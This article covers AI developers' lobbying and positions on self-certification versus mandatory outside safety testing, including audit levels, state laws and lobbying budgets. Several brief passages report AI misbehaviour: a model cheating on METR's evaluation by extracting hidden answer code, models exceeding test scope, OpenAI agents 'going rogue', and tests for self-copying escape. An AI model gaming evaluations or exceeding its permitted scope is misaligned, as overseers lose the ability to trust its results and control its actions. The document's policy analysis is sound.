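# Lobbying by AI developers over self-certification and mandatory external safety testing

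## Who can check an AI model, and what the dispute is about

Before a company releases an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) model, its staff usually test it for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. In the United States, the company then decides for itself what the results mean and whether to release the model. Campaigners, some legislators and some of the companies want outsiders to share in these decisions, but they disagree about how much say outsiders should have. Both the companies and their opponents lobby on the question.

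California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on "frontier" models, meaning models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), put only a handful of models above that threshold in July 2026 and cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Rules that only a few companies are fighting over now may therefore soon apply to many more. California and Illinois place their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

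Frontier developers train the most capable general-purpose models and include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They would have to submit to whatever checks lawmakers adopt, and they disagree about what those checks should be. Venture investors own shares in AI companies and gain when those companies grow. Trade associations such as TechNet and the Chamber of Progress lobby for many companies at once. Safety groups are non-profits that campaign for binding rules. Evaluators test models. METR, a non-profit, measures how long a task a model can finish on its own, and Apollo Research looks for signs that a model would secretly work against its developer. Evaluators have interests too. Hatheway (2026) points out in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that METR receives computing credits from companies it works with.

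The federal government's own tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in June 2025, and still has no permanent basis in law, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Its official name has been CAISSI since the autumn of 2026. The extra letter comes from "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. CAISI tests models only by voluntary agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements since 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new ones in May 2026. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

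The center's remit covers cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. NIST's official description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, also lists among its duties acting as industry's main contact in government and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. These are unusual tasks for an examiner. The Associated Press reports in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that the center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

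### Four questions

"Independent testing" or "oversight" of an AI model involves separate decisions about who writes the standard, who tests, who sees the results, and who can stop a release. A proposal can set strict rules for one of these and none for another, but people in this debate often speak as though a law either provides oversight or leaves it out.

A standard specifies which abilities count as dangerous, how to measure them and what score is too high. At present the usual standard is the developer's own safety framework, a published document in which the company states which dangers it tests for and what it will do at each level. Illinois law will require large developers to have one. According to Crowell & Moring, it must cover subjects including how the company assesses catastrophic risks, secures the model against theft and responds to incidents. None of these requirements sets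 a score that a model may not exceed.

Scoring rules can greatly change a test's result. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated often, for instance by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Counting the cheated tasks as failures produced an estimate of about 11 hours, discarding them produced 71, and counting them as successes produced more than 270. METR considered none of these figures robust. If a regulator had set the danger threshold at 50 hours, the model would have fallen below it under the first scoring rule and above it under the other two.

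Independent testers can establish little without access. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) rank outside checks on four levels according to how much the auditor must take on trust. At the lowest level, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about one system. At the next level, auditors see more confidential material and look at the company as a whole. Only at the top level could auditors rule out serious deception by the company, and the two highest levels are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other bodies that assess AI systems, so they have a stake in the demand for audits. Their admission that nobody can yet perform the best kind of audit is more believable because it goes against that interest.

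Outside evaluators have been gaining more access to AI models. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors can see source code, training data and monitoring systems as each evaluation requires. OpenAI made these arrangements itself, and the Associated Press notes that developers can limit evaluators' access or do without their evaluations.

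Contracts mostly determine who sees the results. METR examined GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that rested on confidential information, and METR told readers not to treat the exercise as "robust formal oversight". Government testing does not guarantee public disclosure either. On 3 August 2026, the White House announced that it had finished a voluntary framework for testing models, but it disclosed neither the document nor its metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

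For now, the developer has the power to stop a release, and companies sometimes use it. Anthropic held back its Mythos model over cybersecurity risks. OpenAI's safety committee twice formally asked for a delay, according to court testimony by its chair, Zico Kolter. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), which quotes the testimony, finds this encouraging but complains that outsiders do not know when or why the committee acted.

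Medicine shows why this power should be considered separately from who does the testing. Hatheway offers clinical trials as a case in which society does not leave companies to evaluate their own risks, but drug companies run those trials themselves. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) controls the framework for the trials and the decision that follows, so a company can do all the testing without making the final decision. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes similar powers over medical devices that use AI, for which the FDA can order recalls, require label changes and withdraw authorisation.

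Self-regulation means that companies set and enforce their own rules, individually or through an industry body. Self-certification, a narrower term, means that the developer declares that its model or conduct meets a standard, which someone else, even a government, may have written. External testing means that people whom the developer does not employ examine the model. An audit is an outside check on whether the company followed a stated standard, and an auditor can carry one out by reading records and interviewing staff, without running the model.

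### From a company's own rules to a licence

The table orders the main options by how much of the judgement they shift from the developer to others. Each entry describes the option's typical form, but real proposals vary.

| Option | Who writes the standard | Who tests | Who sees the results | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own safety framework | Developer | Developer | Developer, and the public as far as the developer chooses | Developer |
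| Voluntary testing by outsiders | Developer and tester, by agreement | Evaluator or government body | Developer and tester; others if the contract allows | Developer |
| Industry standards body | Companies jointly | Each company, or a tester it hires | The body and its members | Developer, at the risk of losing the body's approval |
| Compulsory audit against the developer's own framework | Developer | Developer; the auditor checks its conduct | Auditor and regulator; the public may get a summary | Developer, at the risk of a penalty |
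| Compulsory audit against public standards | Government, or a body answerable to it | Developer or outside tester, with an auditor checking | Auditor and regulator; the public may get a summary | Developer, at the risk of a penalty |
| Government review before release | Government | Government body | Government and developer | Government, if the law lets it block |
| Licensing | Government | Developer, outside tester or government | Licensing authority | Licensing authority |

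This ordering is rough, and names can mislead. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme that resembles government review before release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, and developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before they share a model with other trusted partners, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. A clause quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* rules out reading the order as mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting. The scheme therefore ranks with voluntary testing by outsiders on the power to stop a release, but its standard goes further than a compulsory audit against the developer's own framework would, because government officials write the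 benchmark, which is classified and covers cyber skills.

"Auditor" can also mean different things. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*) and agreed in it to work with "independent auditors" (Hindustan Times, *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*). That promise was voluntary, whereas Illinois will require yearly outside audits of large developers from 2028. Other proposals give the job to independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that the government approves and the developer usually chooses and pays.

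### One model under three arrangements

A hypothetical model called Heron is good at finding flaws in software. Its developer's safety framework requires extra safeguards if the model takes over at least 10 of 20 simulated company networks, with one attempt at each. Heron takes over 7, so the company may release it under the framework.

Now suppose the developer voluntarily invites an outside evaluator to test Heron. It supplies a version without the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, as developers frequently do for CAISI. The evaluator allows ten attempts at each network, reasoning that a real attacker would not give up after one, and Heron takes control of 12 networks. The evaluator reports this first to the developer, under a non-disclosure agreement. The developer may add safeguards, or it may answer that its framework specifies a single attempt, release Heron on schedule,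 and use its contract to stop the evaluator from publishing the finding.

In a compulsory audit against the developer's own framework, the auditor checks that the company ran the 20 trials, recorded them honestly and applied its stated threshold. The company did all three, so Heron passes. Such an audit would have caught serious problems, such as a falsified record or a threshold that someone quietly raised the week before release. But the framework gave nobody a reason to look for the figure of 12, so the compulsory audit misses a danger that a voluntary test with no legal force found.

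Under licensing, the authority writes the test. If it requires ten attempts, with refusals removed, and sets the limit at 10 networks, Heron fails, and the developer cannot release it until further safeguards satisfy the authority. Whether the public gains depends on the quality of the test. If the simulated networks lack the defences that real companies have, Heron's release may be delayed for months for no good reason, along with the work of security teams who would have used it to find flaws in their own systems. The authority also needs secure facilities. OpenAI has described tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, which uses controlled ranges that mimic real networks. In an evaluation that began in July 2026, models from OpenAI and another developer sometimes went beyond the scope of the test.

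Heron is the same program throughout. An audit against a public standard with ten attempts would also have produced the 12, but the developer could then have released the model and taken the penalty. A company that wants to control its release dates may therefore find it worthwhile to concede an audit in order to keep the power to write the standard.

### Telling whether lobbying made a difference

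A company's motive for wanting an outcome does not prove that the company caused it. The order of 2 June is an example. Trump was due to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, saying that he disliked "certain aspects" of it. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the delay followed calls from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been his AI adviser, and from other technology leaders. But Trump said he was concerned that such a policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026).

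A weaker order followed the calls, but the calls may not have caused the change. Hatheway notes that this administration had spent its first year dismantling Biden-era safety frameworks, and it might have dropped the broader text without being asked. It is also possible that the callers gave Trump the worry he then stated as his own, in which case both the calls and his worry explain the change.

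The effect of lobbying is the difference between how likely the outcome was with it and how likely it would have been without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a voluntary order had a 90% chance after the calls and would have had a 70% chance without them. Assuming lobbying never backfires, the order would have come anyway in 70 of every 90 cases where it was issued, and lobbying made the difference in the other 20, or 22%. If the chance without the calls was only 10%, lobbying made the difference in 80 of every 90 cases, or 89%, although an observer would see the same calls and the same order.

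Nobody can observe what would have happened without the lobbying, but some evidence bears on it. Successive drafts are the most useful, especially when a clause disappears soon after a company asks in writing for its removal, or when the company's own wording replaces it. Other relevant evidence includes what the official thought before the company made contact, whether other pressures favored the same outcome, and how similar bills fared where the same companies lobbied less. Reports of phone calls are weak evidence because they establish contact but reveal little about its effect.

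Observers can also underestimate a company's influence. A company that loses the final vote may already have persuaded a committee to weaken the bill. A legislator who expects a fight may leave mandatory testing out of the first draft, so there is no lobbying to record. Public support is also ambiguous, because a company may endorse a bill it likes, one it expects to pass anyway, or one that would prevent stricter rules.

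Regulatory capture is a more serious charge than influence. It means that an industry has steered public rules towards its own interests and away from the public's, so an accuser has to show harm as well as steering. If a developer's engineers persuade a legislator to drop a test that does not work, they have influenced the law, but the public may be better off. The worries about CAISI are about capture. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that in October 2026 the White House planned to move three of the centre's senior officials into its own offices. Critics told the Associated Press that the government might alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others thought that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. The known facts are a changed reporting line and a halt in publication, which are consistent with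 capture but also with a government that wants to keep security findings secret. Nobody has yet identified a finding that officials changed for a company's benefit.

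## What developers and safety groups argue, and how their positions moved

Several AI companies have changed their positions on outside testing since 2023, and OpenAI has done so twice. It first asked Congress for a licensing agency, then asked the White House for voluntary tests and relief from state laws, and then called for mandatory national rules. Chris Lehane, who runs its global affairs, signed the last two requests.

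### From licensing to light rules, 2023 to 2025

In May 2023 a senator asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, which rules he would make if he could. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, he proposed three. A new agency would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. A model would have to pass specific tests before deployment, such as a test of whether it could copy itself and escape onto the internet. Independent experts would then audit whether the model met the stated thresholds. No American state has since enacted rules this strict.

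Altman qualified his support for licensing at the same hearing, telling another senator that it was for much more powerful future systems and that the models of 2023 did not need it. His prepared text, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), was also milder. In it he wrote that the government "should consider" a combination of "licensing or registration", and a registration rule could leave the release decision with the company. Other firms disagreed with him from the start. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, opposed a new agency and wanted rules on risky uses of AI. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that companies should be free to build AI as fast as they can.

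In mid-2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. In *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*, Miller (2024) collected the companies' accounts of how they were keeping these commitments. All said they tested new systems internally and externally, but none used the word "audit". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was already saying that powerful systems would need mandatory safety testing within about a year.

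OpenAI was moving the other way. In March 2025, Lehane (2025) proposed to the White House that companies work with federal testers on a "purely voluntary and optional basis" in exchange for relief from the 781 AI-related bills then before state legislatures. Google also wanted federal law to displace state AI laws, according to TechTarget's *Google, OpenAI target state laws in AI action plan*.

Altman returned to the Senate that May. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) reports that he called prior government approval of models "disastrous". Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, summarises the same exchange as a rejection of proposals that developers vet their own systems before release. That would be a much bigger retreat than one from licensing, since it would mean opposing a legal duty to do what OpenAI said it already did. Tech Brew's version is probably better,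 because it also gives the senators' question, which was about licensing.

At the same hearing, Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the country needed NIST to set AI standards. Altman replied, "I don't think we need it", though he added that it could help. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said yes, but explained that standards often begin elsewhere and then go to NIST for adoption. Microsoft was therefore more willing than OpenAI to have official standards, on the understanding that industry might draft them first. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, saw the companies' enthusiasm for voluntary tests that autumn as an attempt to avoid strict American and British rules.

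### The return to mandates in 2026

Anthropic had backed disclosure laws during 2025, according to BeInCrypto's *Dario Amodei Demands Power to Block Unsafe AI*. On 10 June 2026 it went further and, according to The Decoder, proposed compulsory third-party tests in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. A government agency could block or withdraw a model, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. Under OpenAI's blueprint, published eight days before Anthropic's plan, the evaluator could not block a deployment (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026).

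Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, followed with a proposal in July. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight. Developers would at first submit models to it voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Altman, writing in the Financial Times, preferred an international forum that would certify countries and companies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes the three plans as converging, and all three men do want outside scrutiny before release. But only Amodei would, from the first day, give a government agency the power to stop a model.

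Peers reports in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called the Hassabis plan "important". Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also praised it, and Axios had heard that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was writing his own memo. The plan would start out voluntary, so praising it commits them to little. xAI and Meta have made firmer commitments, including the White House accord of September, but these are also voluntary.

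On 9 September OpenAI reversed its 2025 position. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for "mandatory, capability-based" national regulation with common tests and independent assessment, and wanted Congress to act before it adjourned. The request came after some of OpenAI's agents went rogue, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Lehane refers readers to the June blueprint for the details.

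| Company | Date | What it proposed or accepted | Who could stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May 2023 | Licensing agency, set tests, independent audits | Licensing agency |
| OpenAI | March 2025 | Voluntary federal testing, relief from state laws | Developer |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | Mandatory national rules, independent assessment | Developer, under the June blueprint |
| Anthropic | Autumn 2024 | Mandatory testing within about a year | Left open |
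| Anthropic | June 2026 | Mandatory third-party testing | Government agency |
| Google | March 2025 | Federal law in place of state laws | Left open |
| Google DeepMind | July 2026 | Industry-funded standards body | Developer at first; the body might later control access to the market |
| Microsoft | May 2025 | NIST standards, with industry drafting | Developer |
| Meta | July 2023, September 2026 | Voluntary commitments, then the White House accord | Developer |
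| xAI | May and September 2026 | Voluntary federal testing, then the White House accord | Developer |
| Andreessen Horowitz | June 2023 | Freedom to build without special limits | Developer |

Lehane attributes OpenAI's latest change to a "recent jump in capabilities". That fits the timing and Altman's 2023 comment that licensing was for later systems. But it does not explain why OpenAI wanted weaker rules in 2025, when models were much stronger than in 2023. Politics explains both changes better. By 2025 a new administration hostile to regulation had taken office, and by the summer of 2026 it had twice intervened to restrict or delay advanced models. OpenAI's requests shifted with the administration's position each time. The two explanations can both be true, though, and the July attack by OpenAI's agents would have alarmed even a company indifferent to politics.

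Safety groups answered OpenAI within a week. On 16 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which campaigns for AI rules, wrote to the Senate's leaders with 19 other organisations, including Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Family Studies. The groups asked that government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards. They also wanted mandatory, independent audits and a federal law that left states free to add stricter rules.

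OpenAI and the coalition are closer than the letter's tone suggests, since both want mandatory rules and outside checks. They differ mainly over who writes the standard. Lehane wants "democratically accountable standards", but he also wants the leading companies to start writing voluntary ones now, "with or without government support", which he says would complement federal rules. These voluntary standards would also give Congress a finished text to copy, the sort of outcome the coalition's first demand is meant to prevent.

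The letter's signatories do not say which part of government would write the standards, and the existing federal tester is short of money and leadership. They also do not explicitly ask for a power to block releases. On that point, Anthropic's plan goes further than the minimum the safety groups proposed to the Senate.

### The case against mandatory testing

Opponents of a mandate argue that tests cannot yet measure danger reliably and that few people are qualified to run them, so a legal duty would produce false assurance. Both premises are largely true. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, varied enormously depending on how it treated cheating. The Institute for Security and Technology says that most of what OpenAI's blueprint needs does not exist yet, including assessor institutions and definitions of the danger thresholds.

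The objection that safety tests are unreliable counts against self-certification too, because a bad test is just as bad when the developer runs it. It is a good reason to avoid a fixed pass mark for now, since a legislature might write a meaningless number into law, but a poor reason to refuse outsiders access, because seeing how a company tests is one way to find out that its tests are bad. The shortage of auditors also depends partly on demand. Illinois has put off its compulsory audits until 2028, which gives firms time to hire and train auditors, although nobody can be sure they will be good.

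A second objection is that mandatory testing puts secrets at risk. Proper testing requires access to source code, unreleased models and perhaps the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and each additional person with access increases the risk of theft. But developers accept the same risk when they invite evaluators in, as OpenAI has done. In 2025 OpenAI also proposed testing on the secure premises of federal agencies. A legal requirement would not make a leak more likely if the same people did the same testing in the same place.

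A company can turn away an evaluator with poor security, but a law requiring external testing might oblige it to admit anyone with a state certificate. Lehane shares this worry and now prefers federal assessments, because Congress could set one standard for assessors' qualifications and security. For OpenAI at least, the secrecy objection has become an argument about who should accredit the testers.

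Competition with China was developers' favourite argument in 2025. In March, Lehane warned that America's lead was "not wide and is narrowing", and that state laws would be easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones. The argument holds only if testing delays American models, America loses its lead because of the delay, and losing the lead would be worse than whatever the tests would have caught.

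How much a review delay reduces the American lead over China depends on whether engineers can keep working during it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American developers are 180 days ahead and that every model waits 30 days for review, the longest period in both the Hassabis plan and President Trump's June order. If engineers keep building the next model during the review, each American release slips by the same 30 days, so the lead falls to 150 days and stays there. If work on the next model has to stop, a company with three releases a year loses 90 days every year, and the lead disappears in two years. People who invoke China rarely say whether they mean a review before release or a pause in development, though a pause would reduce the lead far more.

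The third premise is the hardest to test, because doing so means comparing two speculative disasters. Smith told the 2025 hearing that the race would depend on whose technology the rest of the world adopts. If he is right, safety rules might help America by making its products easier to trust. Lehane now makes this argument, calling strong safeguards part of the infrastructure that widespread adoption requires. Both his earlier position and his current one may be right, if the models have become frightening enough to put customers off, but he has offered no measurement of either effect.

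The objection that state laws conflict is based on the large number of AI bills in state legislatures. Lehane counted 781 in March 2025, and by August OpenAI (2025) was citing 1,000. These counts included proposals on any subject touching AI, and legislatures reject most bills. Only three states have passed laws on frontier models. Two laws conflict only if obeying one means breaking the other; otherwise, a company can follow the stricter one. It would still have to file similar reports in several formats, but this would be a modest amount of extra work for OpenAI or Google.

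OpenAI has since played down the problem. In July, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that the states were moving towards a common baseline, which Congress could later adopt. In any case, the objection is about which government should make the rules, and is not a reason to make them voluntary, although OpenAI's 2025 proposal combined the two ideas by offering voluntary federal tests in place of state laws.

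### The case for mandatory testing

Supporters of mandatory external testing first argue that a developer has an interest in passing its own test. In September 2024 Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told a Senate subcommittee that her time at the company had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". William Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI for three years, said that AI companies were putting deployment ahead of rigorous testing. A few weeks later OpenAI raised money at a valuation of $157 billion, up from $86 billion. Miller, who reports all this, also quotes Ben Buchanan, a Biden adviser, who was content with the voluntary commitments because the companies had published the test reports they had promised. Toner and Saunders weren't neutral, since both had left OpenAI and Saunders had lost faith in its decisions, but unlike Buchanan they had seen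 how the company worked from the inside.

The risk of being ruined by a disaster gives a company some reason to be careful, but not enough. Suppose that skipping three months of tests earns a developer $2 billion and adds a 1% chance of an accident that costs the public $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion. But a company worth $100 billion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is $1 billion, which is less than it earns by skipping the tests. This is true even if the company is honest and judges the risk correctly. The incentive influences companies' decisions but doesn't determine all of them, and companies do sometimes hold models back, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

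Competition adds to that pressure. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, warn that it might lead developers to release products sooner and spend less on safety research. Suppose two companies each earn a profit of 9, after accident costs, if both test thoroughly, and 7 if neither does. If only one tests, it loses customers to its faster rival and earns 5, while the rival earns 11. Each company earns more by skipping the tests whatever the other does, so both skip them and earn 7. A law requiring both to test would raise each company's profit to 9.

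This gives a developer an honest commercial reason to ask for regulation of itself. It also exposes a weakness in voluntary schemes, since a company that can leave at any time faces the same temptation as before. But the numbers are based on the assumption that careful testing loses customers. Banks and hospitals may prefer a supplier that tests, in which case the market would reward care without any law. The argument also works only for companies the law can reach, which excludes a Chinese rival selling outside America.

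The third argument is about verification. Almost all the evidence of whether a model is safe is on the developer's computers, and the developer decides what to publish. Buchanan could confirm that the reports had appeared, but an outsider reading one cannot tell which tests the company ran and left out. The coalition complains that neither the public nor lawmakers have any "meaningful insight" into what the models can do.

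Employees sometimes speak up, and companies have disclosed serious incidents themselves, but these are only partial substitutes for outside inspection because both depend on someone inside choosing to talk. Altman accepted the principle in 2023, when he wrote that independent experts should validate OpenAI's approach to safety. This argument seems the strongest of the three because it doesn't require anyone to believe that developers are reckless or dishonest. But it supports less than some campaigners want, since a right to inspect would fully address it. Whether an agency should also be able to stop a release needs further argument.

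### Would mandates entrench the largest firms?

An audit costs roughly the same for any company. A $2 million audit would take 0.4% of revenue at a company with $500 million and 20% at a start-up with $10 million. Axios notes that large developers also have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that certification requires. Critics conclude that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic want regulation because it would keep competitors out. Andreessen warned of a government-protected cartel in a 2023 essay, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's plan would renew such accusations. When OpenAI asked California in August to add rules to its safety law, an expert told Fortune (2026) that preventing catastrophe might be only part of the company's purpose.

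This doesn't explain motive well, because OpenAI had the same lawyers in 2025, when it was lobbying against mandates. But a rule can shut out competitors whether or not anyone intended it to.

Supporters of mandates reply that small firms would be exempt. The $500 million revenue threshold in California and Illinois spares them the heaviest duties, and Lehane wants federal rules to cover only a "handful of well-resourced laboratories". This fully answers the objection for a ten-person start-up. The top of the market was also hard to enter before any state passed a law. Vipra and Korinek argue that the huge fixed cost of training, combined with the low cost of serving each extra customer, already pushes it towards natural monopoly. An audit costs little compared with training. (Vipra and Korinek published through the Brookings Institution, which takes money from Microsoft, Google, Meta and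 Amazon, though their conclusion does not favour those donors.)

The exemption helps mid-sized companies less. A fast-growing developer with $450 million in revenue must prepare for the full set of duties before it has a staff the size of Google's, and some founders might sell to a larger company instead. Exempt firms may also have to meet the standard anyway if hospitals, insurers or government departments refuse to buy from suppliers without a certificate. An exemption from the audit also doesn't change what the standard requires. If the largest developers write the first draft, it will probably describe how they already work, and a newcomer with a different method of making models safe would have to meet a standard based on its rivals' practices.

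Exempting small firms also carries a safety risk. In his September statement, Lehane asks that rules exempt everyone far from the frontier. He also predicts that dangerous capabilities "will not remain confined to a few frontier laboratories", and that open models, which anyone can download and alter, will increasingly approach today's best. If he is right, a small company will soon be able to release a model as dangerous as those that now alarm OpenAI, and a revenue threshold would exempt it from testing. Lawmakers could instead use a capability threshold, as Altman suggested in 2023. That would cover the dangerous model but bring back the burden on the small firm. Someone would also have to test the model first to find out whether it crossed the threshold.

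## Lobbying budgets and election spending

AI developers and their backers spend money on American politics mainly through lobbying and super PACs. Companies pay lobbyists to talk to officeholders. Executives, investors and sometimes companies give to super PACs, whose advertising may influence elections. Disclosure laws cover both kinds of spending, but the records don't show how much anyone spends to influence who tests AI models.

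### What a lobbying report contains

A company that employs its own lobbyists registers with Congress and files a report every quarter. Any outside firm it hires must also register, separately for each client, as Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid did for Anthropic. The law exempts most people who spend less than a fifth of their working time for a client on lobbying. An executive can therefore call the White House occasionally without appearing in any report, and the calls that came before Trump postponed his AI order in May may not appear in the filings.

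Anthropic (2026) reported spending $1.56 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026. It named seven lobbyists, three of whom had previously worked in Congress or the executive branch, and said they had contacted the House, the Senate and the White House. It listed 16 subjects, from export controls to the Census Bureau's budget. The subject most likely to include testing is "Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards", but companies don't have to break down their spending by subject. Anthropic would have spent about $98,000 on this one if its lobbyists split their effort evenly, or $780,000 if they spent half their time on it.

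Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that a company does not have to disclose whether it supported or opposed a bill. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* reports that between July and September, OpenAI lobbied on cybersecurity assessments of frontier models, oversight of AI safety, and antitrust protection for companies that share information. Lehane was publicly asking for mandatory national rules by September, so some of this lobbying probably favoured outside assessment. The filing does not show how much of it did, or what limits OpenAI's lobbyists wanted to put on such assessment.

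Trade associations file lobbying reports under their own names. Suppose that three of an association's ten members oppose a compulsory audit and the other seven have no strong view. The association can write to legislators against the audit on behalf of the industry without any of the three signing the letter. A member that favours audits may even help fund the campaign against them through its dues. The sums are modest. Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, reports in *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) that TechNet spent $440,000 on federal lobbying from April to June and that NetChoice, another technology association, spent $60,000.

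In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum to engage with governments on AI policy. The forum did not plan to lobby, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023).

### Federal lobbying in 2026

The table shows each company's federal lobbying spending in millions of dollars. The April to June figures come from Issue One, and the January to March figures come from an Issue One list reprinted by the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group critical of large technology companies. Meta's third-quarter figure comes from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), and those for Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). For Google and Microsoft, the last column gives only usual quarterly levels, from UA.News.

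| Company | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 7.1 | nearly 6 | 5.9 |
| Google (as Alphabet, its parent) | 4.1 | 5.3 | usually over 3 |
| Microsoft | 2.6 | about 3 | usually at least 2 |
| Anthropic | 1.6 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| Nvidia | 1.3 | 1.25 | 2.15 |
| OpenAI | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.53 |

*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), puts the third-quarter total for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, but the figures in the table add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting, because Nvidia uses the tax code's definition of lobbying and the other two use the lobbying law's. That difference makes the companies hard to compare, but it doesn't explain why adding the same three numbers would give different totals. POGO may have added what outside firms reported earning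 from these clients, in which case it may have counted some payments twice.

The AI laboratories' lobbying budgets have grown quickly from almost nothing. Anthropic spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of 2023, by Axios' count, and about 42 times as much three years later. Meta still spends nearly three times as much as Anthropic, but it lobbies on many other issues. For instance, Issue One reports that Meta tried to get legal immunity written into a child-safety bill. Anthropic quite possibly spends more than Meta on lobbying over rules for testing models.

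AI companies may be spending more on lobbying for reasons other than resisting regulation. The Financial Times reported in July that federal rules on releasing new models were among the main subjects of their lobbying, after the government stopped the launch of Anthropic's Fable model in June. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), which summarises that report, quotes Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, who thinks the companies have been lobbying for government support as much as against regulation. Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work for all clients in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, but that work covered far more than safety.

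Neither Issue One nor POGO includes safety groups in its totals, so their figures don't show how far developers outspend those groups. Tax law limits how much some of them can lobby. A charity that opts for the tax code's spending test may spend at most $1 million a year on lobbying, which is less than OpenAI spent in the second quarter alone. Groups that want to lobby more have to use another kind of non-profit, whose donors get no tax deduction. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the safety group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". That is too strong, since Anthropic, which outspends OpenAI, has proposed compulsory tests that could block a release. But he is very likely right that the companies have far more to spend than the safety groups.

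They also have more lobbyists. The six companies in the table paid for 324 in the second quarter, by Issue One's count, or about one for every 1.7 members of Congress. Michael Beckel, who works on money in politics at Issue One, told Fortune (2026) that companies want "friends in Washington who will listen to their perspectives".

### Leading the Future and Public First

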